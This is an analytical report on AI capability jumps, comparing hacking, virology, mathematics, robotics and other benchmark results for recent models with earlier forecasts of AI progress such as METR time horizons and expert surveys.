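If general gains caused the jump in hacking, general capabilities should have jumped too, and Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index shows that they did. Its scores rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the lead-up to Mythos Preview as before, depending on where the company divided the trend. Anthropic attributes the faster rise to specific advances by its human researchers but keeps the details secret. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that this general jump matters more than the hacking skills that got most of the attention.

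A later statement by Anthropic, quoted in the discussion of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, gives the size of the jump. The company's best scores had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line. This puts it

5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years

or about five months, ahead of schedule. Opus 4.7 was one point above the line, which is less than a month.

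Mythos Preview was therefore about five months ahead of trend in general capability and seven in hacking. Since Epoch AI's interval for hacking runs from 3 to 13 months, the difference could easily be zero. It could also be as much as eight months, so the comparison does not rule out a large contribution from targeted training. One trend also follows only Anthropic's models, while the other follows the best models from all developers. Anthropic's index consists mostly of internal tests that the company has not listed. If many of them involve security, the model's hacking skills would have raised its general score.

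The two explanations do make different predictions. If general gains were responsible, a model's success at hacking should rise by as much as its general score implies. With targeted training, it should rise by more. Checking this requires knowing how steeply success on each task depends on the general score, which is the discrimination, a, in the formula for such indices. Writing P₁ and P₂ for the old and new success rates, and Δθ for the increase in the general score, the formula gives

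a = [ln(P₂ / (1 − P₂)) − ln(P₁ / (1 − P₁))] / Δθ

Two months of ordinary progress adds 2.3 points. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend line, Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher than Opus 4.6. The last column shows how steeply performance on each task would have to rise with the score for those eight points to explain the whole improvement.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Discrimination needed |
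|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the Firefox flaws | Under 1% | 72% | About 0.7 |
| Exploiting the flaws in ExploitGym | 1.7% | 17% | About 0.3 |
| Reproducing known flaws from a description (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% | About 0.1 |

At a discrimination of 0.7, a model would go from 10% to 90% success with a gain of about six points, which is less than six months of ordinary progress. At 0.3, the same change would take a little over a year. A value of 0.7 is very steep, but it might fit the Firefox test, because nearly all its attempts depended on the same two flaws. No one can say whether these values are right, because earlier models nearly always failed at exploitation. The size of the jump cannot show which explanation is right, because someone who believes in general gains can always suppose afterwards that a task was steep enough.

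Another clue is that later versions of Mythos Preview seem better at hacking than earlier ones. Epoch AI distinguishes an early checkpoint, whose hacking skills were close to those of GPT-5.5, from the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. In AISI's tests, a newer checkpoint completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for an earlier one. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had never completed it. With so few attempts, either difference could be due to chance, but both are in the same direction as the difference on Epoch AI's index.

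The checkpoints probably shared the same pretraining. If so, a good part of the model's lead over GPT-5.5 came from post-training, which would weaken any explanation based on model size alone. We still wouldn't know whether the later post-training consisted of general programming, security tasks or both.

### Later models

The prediction about open models came true about half a year after Mythos Preview, with the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But this outcome fits both explanations, because competitors would catch up quickly whether they could copy Anthropic's practice tasks or their models were improving in general. In May, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic also expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months.

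How Moonshot caught up is more informative, since it had removed the dedicated security tasks before release and most of the improvement remained. This contradicts the idea that a model needs dedicated hacking practice to reach this level. It suggests Anthropic could have reached it without such practice, but doesn't show whether it did.

Anthropic could provide much better evidence by testing the checkpoints it saved between stages of post-training. If success at writing exploits rose sharply during a stage with only ordinary programming tasks, the company's explanation would be hard to dispute. A sharp rise during a stage with security tasks would suggest that those tasks mattered, even if none of them rewarded an exploit. Anthropic has given outside reviewers extra details about the research behind the general jump, but it has published neither a breakdown of its RL tasks nor hacking scores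 for each stage.

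## Expert skills in biology, mathematics and other fields

Hacking is unusually easy to train for, so Claude Mythos Preview may be a poor guide to skills in other fields. The relevant evidence for each field is what models achieved, what developers have disclosed about specialised training, and how abruptly the models improved.

### Virology questions

The Virology Capabilities Test, introduced by Götting, Medeiros and colleagues in April 2025, covers laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) it measures knowledge relevant to misuse, not the ability to carry out an attack. When the test appeared, the best model, OpenAI's o3, already scored 44%, twice the 22% average of virologists with internet access on questions from their own specialities.

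Progress since then has been gradual. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports a score of about 61%, three points higher than that of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The model scored about the same on a newer version of the test that is harder to pass by shortcuts. It did worse than earlier models on two other biology tests, and SecureBio saw no step change in its biological abilities.

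GPT-6 Astra set records in mathematics and science, but a commentary on its system card, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, notes that the model gained little over GPT-5.6 Sol on the biology tests. The commentary treats this as a reason to doubt that the model was a huge advance in everything.

The formula behind capability indices can be used to estimate how slowly virology scores rise. At Epoch AI's estimate of 16.6 points a year, the best general score rose by about 26 points in the 19 months between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If that rise took virology scores from 44% to 61%, the test's discrimination, which measures how steeply scores rise with general capability, is only about 0.026. At the same pace, scores would take ten years to rise from 10% to 90%. This calculation is rough, partly because the set of questions has changed since 2025.

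The slow rise may have several causes. Laboratory workers may seldom write down what they know about failed experiments, and some of the official answers may be debatable. Developers may also have removed some of the relevant knowledge when they filtered harmful text from pretraining data. Developers have not disclosed how much they train their models on laboratory troubleshooting, so the scores do not show which of these causes matters most.

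### Protein design

Researchers usually design proteins with specialised models. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general-purpose models could do this with reasoning and code. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. The protein company Onava made 322 candidates and found that 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets.

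The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares this with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is loose. Success varied a great deal between targets. oaoage lists 18 successes for one target and only one for another. In a second experiment, the models redesigned the parts of small antibodies that attach to a target, and 128 of 182 new sequences (70%) bound. This task was easier because the rest of the antibody was already known to work.

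OpenAI's claim that the models needed no specialised biology model is about the tools they used while designing, not the data they were trained on. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4b micro, trained on protein sequences enriched with information about their function and evolution. If OpenAI used similar data to train GPT-6, its skill at design would come partly from targeted training.

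It is also unclear how abrupt the change was, because Onava did not test designs from older models. On a computer-based test of ranking mutations by their effect on a protein's stability, GPT-6.2 scored 0.57 and GPT-5.6 scored 0.41, according to oaoage. That is a solid improvement, but not a change from failure to success. The models were still weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence.

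### Mathematics

In 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. People first translated the problems into a formal language in which a computer can check proofs, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold-medal score. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's four-and-a-half-hour time limit.

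OpenAI attributed its result to general-purpose RL and more computation per answer, not to methods designed for the contest. Google DeepMind said it had trained its version of Gemini with RL that drew on theorem-proving data. It also gave the model a collection of good solutions and some advice on approaching Olympiad problems. So some work aimed specifically at mathematics continued after the move from specialised provers to general models.

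Scores on research-level problems then rose quickly. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems whose answers a program can check. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

This is a clear capability threshold, but the rise took 14 months, which is longer than the gap between two releases. At 16.6 index points a year, the rise corresponds to a discrimination of about 0.34, about 13 times the value for the virology test. Steady general improvement could have produced the whole rise, but only if mathematics scores increase far more steeply with general ability than virology scores do. Heavy training in mathematics would produce the same difference in steepness.

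Models have also solved problems whose answers nobody knew. OpenAI published two results on the gaps between prime numbers alongside its new model (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists other recent achievements, including formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

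Open problems have no published solutions for a model to memorise, so these results are good evidence that mathematical training carries over to new mathematics. They are much weaker evidence that an expert skill can appear without training in its field, because mathematics has been a main target of RL since the first reasoning models. Pachocki's observation that solutions to open problems began at a pretraining loss of about 0.76 does not separate the effect of pretraining from that of RL, since the same models also had more RL.

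Computing budgets mattered too. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). A single agent would have to work continuously for a hundred years to match that. A model can therefore solve an open problem if a developer pays for enough attempts, even if any one attempt would almost certainly fail.

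### Historical ciphers

Few developers would have much commercial reason to train a model on historical ciphers, but in the autumn of 2026 general-purpose models solved dozens that people had left unsolved. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes how the engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The model took six hours, and the task required very little knowledge of codebreaking or the period from Church.

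Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP in October that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, so the timing suggests a sudden threshold, but there are no success rates for older models on the same ciphers to compare against. Many of these messages stayed unsolved because nobody had spent time on them, and some of the rush may have come from amateurs who became interested after the first successes.

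Some reported solutions may also be wrong. In *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier passed on a report that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. A reader replied with a link to an attempted refutation. When a long message decrypts into sensible text, there is little doubt that the solution is correct, but a short message may allow several readings.

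The codebreaking skill probably came largely from broader training. Church thought AI's main contribution was persistence, and Schneier compared codebreaking with mathematics, where models do well at searching and testing. A model can write a program to try thousands of keys, check the results for readable words, and change its assumptions if it finds none. Practice at programming and long reasoning would help with this, as would pretraining on old texts in several languages.

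Even so, cipher puzzles may have been part of the training. A developer can generate any number of them and check the answers with a program, so they would be convenient practice for a reasoning model. Developers rarely list their RL tasks, and nobody outside the companies can rule this out. The historian Benjamin Breen argues in *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026) that the models do best where a proposed solution can be clearly proved or disproved. Such problems suit RL, but a model with no practice in the field also benefits, because it can recognise and discard its own mistakes.

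### Robot control

Controlling a robot is further from ordinary text and code, and researchers have measured it better. In Anthropic's tests, frontier models before GPT-6 Astra mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but did better when they supervised a controller that someone else had trained.

When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it highlighted the model's computer use and three-dimensional modelling. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that people noticed the model's skill with robots after the release. An OpenAI employee had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, and many other demonstrations followed.

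In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks with a public ranking of 40 specialised robot models. At each turn, the language model received camera images and the robot's position and chose where the grippers should move. Simple software with no trained components turned that choice into joint movements. GPT-6 Astra completed 22.5% of 2,100 attempts, more than any of the specialised models. GPT-5.5 completed 0.9% with the same software.

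The improvement was abrupt, but GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the time. It was far better than the specialised models at stacking blocks according to written instructions, but far worse at inserting tubes. On tasks that required precision, it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with about 20% for the best specialised model. The comparison is not completely fair, because the language models received a written description of each task and the specialised models did not.

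In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reported how well models controlled a simulated humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task, during which it could write notes and code for later use, and then ten test episodes in new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Results varied greatly by task. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a toy piano, using an abacus or fitting a part on a conveyor, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

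These models may have had more training for robotics than it seems. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) describes them as not built specifically for robots, but a general-purpose model can still have had some robot practice. The employee with the paintbrushes worked on robotics at OpenAI, and the company was reportedly hiring specialists in humanoid robots, according to the technology site Built In.

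The robot-testing company Playground looked for signs of such practice by comparing models' robot skill with their general ability. The same kind of comparison would help to explain Mythos Preview's hacking. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) rates 21 language models on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival. Models with better coding scores generally controlled robots better (rank correlation 0.81). However, GPT-6.2 Astra was 382 points above the level that its coding scores predicted, which multiplies its odds by about nine, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 190 points above. Both gaps changed little after also correcting for general intelligence scores.

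Playground believes the companies fine-tuned these models for robots, but its data cannot confirm this. If they did, OpenAI's two jumps had different causes. GPT-6 Astra's rise in September could still be mostly transfer from coding and spatial reasoning, since models released before October typically stayed within about 160 points of the trend. The further rise in November would be partly due to targeted training. A sudden gain in another general skill, most likely vision, would also fit the data.

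### Visual perception

Models that can prove theorems still make elementary mistakes about pictures. Humanity's First Exam consists of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. Errors of visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers from 18 recent models. Since 58% of the questions include an image, models made mistakes at least twice as often on those as on text-only questions.

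Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already got wrong, so the test exaggerates how often models fail. A more informative result is that people did worst on the mathematical and logical questions and best on the visual ones, while models did the opposite.

Extra reasoning also helped much less with visual questions. The researchers grouped the questions into sets of four variants and calculated the chance that a model would answer all four correctly four times in a row. When Gemini 4 Carbon used less reasoning, this measure fell from 98% to 55% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 70% to 67% on visual ones. Better reasoning cannot supply a visual detail that the model failed to detect, so gains from reasoning training may not carry over to vision.

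The newest models are still catching up quickly. On the visual questions, the consistency measure rose from 31% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62% for Claude Fable 5.2, and from 74% for GPT-6 Astra to 90% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The measure requires 16 correct answers, which makes such gains look larger, as happens with any task that requires a chain of correct steps. Across all the questions, the two Claude models differed by 24 points on this measure but by only eight on a single attempt.

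Vision may explain part of the unexpected robot skill. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, visual consistency rose by 16 points and Playground's robot rating by 317. Between Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, coding improved more, but visual consistency rose by only three points and the robot rating by 70. Two pairs of models cannot prove a connection, and practice with robots could have improved vision. But the pattern fits the multiplicative account, in which progress on the weakest component makes a whole skill possible.

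Weak perception can also keep models from using abilities they show in text. Bhamidipaty and colleagues gave five Claude models everyday situations, first as written questions and then as tasks for a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in the written version but often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The scenarios were designed to expose failures, so this rate does not apply to ordinary use.

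### Judging research proposals

Some skills have hardly improved. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

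The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice on 60% of the pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Other researchers agreed on an estimated 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although they were among the best models at long tasks on a computer. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two of them scored near chance and one scored below it.

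With 92 pairs, a model's score is uncertain by about ten points in either direction, so the test could miss a modest improvement but not a rise as large as the one in mathematics. A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The models also did better on a variant in which the paired proposals answered different research questions. Claude Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in that variant, which suggests some ability that the main score understates.

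A developer cannot easily train this skill with automatic rewards, because nobody can check quickly whether a research idea is good. A model also cannot check its own choice the way it can check its solution to a cipher. The flat scores therefore fit both the view that RL on the task itself drives progress and the view that general ability helps most where a model can test its answers. They are evidence against the idea that general improvement raises every expert skill at a similar rate.

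The table compares the fields on the three questions.

| Field | What models achieved | Specialised training | How abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | About 61%, against 22% for experts | Undisclosed; some developers filter biology data | Gradual since 2025 |
| Protein design | 10.9% of designs bound, with help from specialised models | OpenAI had trained an earlier protein model; its role in GPT-6 is unknown | Unclear, with no laboratory results for older models |
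| Mathematics | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, and solutions to open problems | Extensive RL | From about 5% in 14 months |
| Historical ciphers | Dozens of solutions | Probably little, but undisclosed | Apparently within weeks, without a baseline |
| Robot control | 61 of 100 episodes with a simulated humanoid | Suspected in the newest models | From 0.9% to 22.5% on RoboDojo between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra |
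| Visual perception | Still the main source of errors on easy questions | Undisclosed | Fast recent gains, which the scoring enlarges |
| Judging research proposals | 60% at best, against 77% for researchers | Hard to train with automatic rewards | No clear improvement |

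## Forecasts of AI capabilities compared with the results

A forecaster can misjudge a capability threshold by being wrong about how fast models improve in general, or about the level of general capability at which the skill appears. Most published forecasts combine these two estimates, but it is often possible to tell which was wrong by comparing errors on several tests. Some skills also appear that nobody had thought to ask about.

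### Predictions from smaller models

OpenAI made some of the best-known formal forecasts before it finished training GPT-4. According to its technical report of 2023, the company fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve predicted the final loss accurately. It also predicted part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. For a group of problems, it used the formula

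−average of ln(pass rate) = α × C⁻ᵏ

where C is training compute and α and k are constants estimated from the smaller models. Suppose a small model solves each problem in a group 5% of the time, so the left side is 3.0, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies that by 0.6 (both numbers are invented). The pass rate then rises to 17%, 34% and 52%. A thousandfold increase takes the model across the threshold, and the small models' results are enough to predict it.

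The formula works only if the small models sometimes succeed, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the others into six groups by difficulty and predicted GPT-4's performance well on most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. A new model's success would be most surprising on the problems OpenAI left out. The same report describes a reasoning task, Hindsight Neglect, on which performance had been falling as models got larger until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

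*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) describes a way to estimate when language models will start to succeed at a task, using smaller models that still score at chance. Fine-tuning on examples of the task lets models succeed at a smaller size, and more examples lower that size further. The researchers fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data and measured how much this lowered the size needed. They then extrapolated back towards no fine-tuning to estimate the size an ordinary pretrained model would need.

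They tested this on four benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of mathematics word problems, where larger open models had already passed the turning point. In the best cases, they could tell whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would have the skill. Training compute has grown by roughly that much each year recently. Even this much warning is useful, because formulas that predict scores directly from loss failed on most of the tests that Lourie and colleagues examined.

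The method predicts only the level at which a skill appears. It requires a test for the skill and enough examples to train on, which are hard to get for skills such as writing exploits. It predicts when pretraining alone will produce the skill, so a developer who adds reinforcement learning may produce it sooner.

### Scores on agent tasks

Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods on the results of 38 earlier models, then applied one of them to agents. They predicted models' Elo ratings, which come from people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, from release dates, and then predicted benchmark scores from those ratings. The forecast could therefore be wrong about how fast models improve in general or about the Elo rating at which agents acquire the skill.

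"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities", published in early 2025, predicted scores for the start of 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems in open-source software. It predicted 54% for an agent with little elicitation and 87% for the best agents. Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about six points below the forecast for the best agents. The same model scored about 74% in a deliberately minimal harness, about 20 points above the forecast for agents with little elicitation.

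A mistake about the general pace would have made both forecasts too high or both too low. More likely, newer models depended less on the harness, which narrowed the gap between simple and elaborate agents. The comparison is rough because the minimal harness was not the one Pimpale and colleagues used. They had also warned that their method did not account for models' growing use of computation while answering.

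### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon has become the most widely used trend for long-range forecasts. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to models. In one of the longer tasks, described by the newsletter Understanding AI, human programmers take about eight hours to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by rewriting parts of it for graphics chips.

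For each model, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's 50% horizon, the probability of success is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's original study, the length of task that models completed 80% of the time was about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that value, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours. If the curve still holds at 99%, the horizon at that success rate is under four minutes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that there are no data at 95% or 99%.

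In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of human labour that a model can replace half the time. This differs from how long the model can work by itself, because models usually finish much faster than people. In the same note, METR estimates Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is 11 times the lower, a gap equal to 14 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

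### How fast time horizons have grown

Wijk and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for the year so far, compared with 185 days in 2024. Even so, horizons had not reached the eight hours that Greenblatt had thought plausible by then, and he concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than before.

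In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks for its Time Horizon 1.1 update. Its estimate of the doubling time for the most recent models fell from 109 days to 89. A fit that starts in 2024 gives about four months and one limited to 2025 gives about three, so people often quote around 3.5 months. A horizon of five hours would grow in a year to 16 hours if it doubled every seven months, 40 hours if it doubled every four months, and 80 hours if it doubled every three months.

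In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a mid-January forecast of the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026. The median was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that the horizon would exceed about 40 hours. METR then estimated the horizon of Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too low and expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by December.

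That revision was based on more than the estimate for Opus 4.6, which had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once. A test this close to saturation can show that a model is good at long tasks, but it can hardly distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 60-hour one.

Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the individual time horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in these human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, all the horizons double and the doubling time stays the same.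 However, an error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. This could happen if METR's longest tasks went to its most skilled human testers, but ErnestScribbler could not check whether they did.

Increasing a model's time horizon by a given factor is harder at some task lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found, across 228 tasks and 26 models, that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who assumes steady doubling may mistake rapid gains in an easy range for faster general progress.

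Measured capability also depends on the type of task. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an important part of the range of task lengths contained only 14 tasks, mostly hacking challenges and machine-learning engineering. OpenAI has openly trained for both, so targeted training could raise the horizon without a similar gain on other tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that models' 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of four. With that expectation, even a perfect forecast of METR's trend would have underestimated what models can do on the easily checked tasks.

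In METR's latest update, from November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, gives a four-month doubling time for the earlier plot. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that depend on judgment. For example, when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

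### Time horizons inside AI companies

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what models can do in real work. Naam used data OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI, including OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Since METR had not measured all the relevant models, Naam estimated their horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the same models' horizons on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's.

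A second comparison used the best model available on 1 September, which had an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. *AI 2027 (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025)*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, had implied horizons more than 100 times as long as either company's. Naam also found that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

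*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), which also draws on OpenAI's data, reports that agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The 50% horizon on this work must therefore be around two hours, about ten times the 80% horizon of twelve minutes. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). When success depends so much on the kind of task, even short tasks include some that models usually fail, and this lowers the 80% horizon more than the 50% one.

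Critics replied that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible, for example because an agent lacks access to a system it needs. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, a model must then succeed on 94% of the rest. In METR's formula, with the value of β used above, this makes the 80% horizon five times shorter but the 50% horizon only about a third shorter. If more than 20% of the tasks are impossible, there is no 80% horizon.

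Impossible tasks could explain much of the gap, but not why it would widen. If their share stays constant, a model that doubles its horizon on the possible tasks also doubles the 80% horizon that Naam measured. The slower growth is therefore harder to dismiss than the large ratios, although it covers only four months. Redwood Research had earlier estimated the gap between METR's tasks and randomly selected internal tasks at a factor of only two or three, and saw no sign that it was growing quickly. That estimate seems to be for 50% success, where impossible tasks matter much less.

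Critics also suggested that the capabilities index was a poor basis for estimating horizons, and that Anthropic might be far ahead of the two companies in the data. Naam had little data from Anthropic to check this. The dispute is mainly about how a known rise in benchmark scores translates into useful skill at work. Naam's figures are evidence against forecasts that treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to a model, but they don't show that models stopped improving on the benchmarks.

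### What human forecasters expected

Forecasters have usually underestimated AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on existential risk with 80 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and 89 experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the tournament's design. The median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI models reached that standard in 2025.

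In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with the results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that the leaders' predictions held up fairly well if "six months" was read as six to 18 months. Todd also scored forecasts Todd made after joining an expert forecasting panel in August 2025. Three were within the stated intervals, and two were far too low.

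The table combines some of these results with a separate survey, reported by Epoch AI, of forecasts for the end of 2025. The last column is a judgment about which kind of error mattered most.

| Forecast | Predicted | Result | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey median for FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Hardly any error |
| Survey median for OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Unclear |
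| Survey median for Cybench (hacking), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Level at which the skill appears |
| Todd for LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | Mostly the level |
| Todd for FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Mostly the level |
| Most of the panel for METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 | Pace of general progress |
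| AI researchers for a famous unsolved mathematics problem | About 2054 | 2026 | Level, and probably pace |

The survey's forecast for Cybench was too low, but its medians for FrontierMath and for RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, were nearly right. If the respondents had expected slow progress in general, their forecasts should have been too low on all three tests. They seem to have underestimated progress in hacking in particular, more than a year before Claude Mythos Preview made the same kind of error much more obvious.

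Todd attributes the low forecasts partly to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd therefore often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Epoch AI found that the new trend was almost twice as fast, so a forecast halfway between them would understate the pace by about a quarter. That error is too small to explain the miss on FrontierMath, where Todd expected models to need about 16 months to reach 32% and they passed it in under five. Most of that miss must have come from mathematics scores rising more steeply with general ability than Todd expected, possibly because developers trained heavily on mathematics.

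Todd gives another explanation that fits this. Todd had not fully appreciated that, with steady progress, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, someone who expects it to gain two points every six months will predict 8% after another year, while someone who expects it to keep doubling will predict 16%. The difference is largest when scores are low, which is when a forecast of a threshold would be most useful.

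In the December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences were asked when AI would solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly from a belief that new insights would be much harder for models than difficult questions with known answers. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came in September 2026. Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who had predicted something similar, and Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". One correct forecast is weak evidence of skill, though, because when people make many bold forecasts, a few will come true by luck.

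Todd's review is useful for seeing which way the forecasts erred, but it does not rank forecasters systematically. Todd chose the questions, and several concern fields where AI improved unusually fast, such as mathematics and programming. In a similar review of questions about virology or research judgment, the forecasts might have been about right or too high.

### Predicting a change of pace

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, later raised this figure to about 75%. The scenario described the course of events its authors thought most likely, but their median dates were somewhat later, so slower progress than in the scenario did not by itself mean their forecast was too aggressive.

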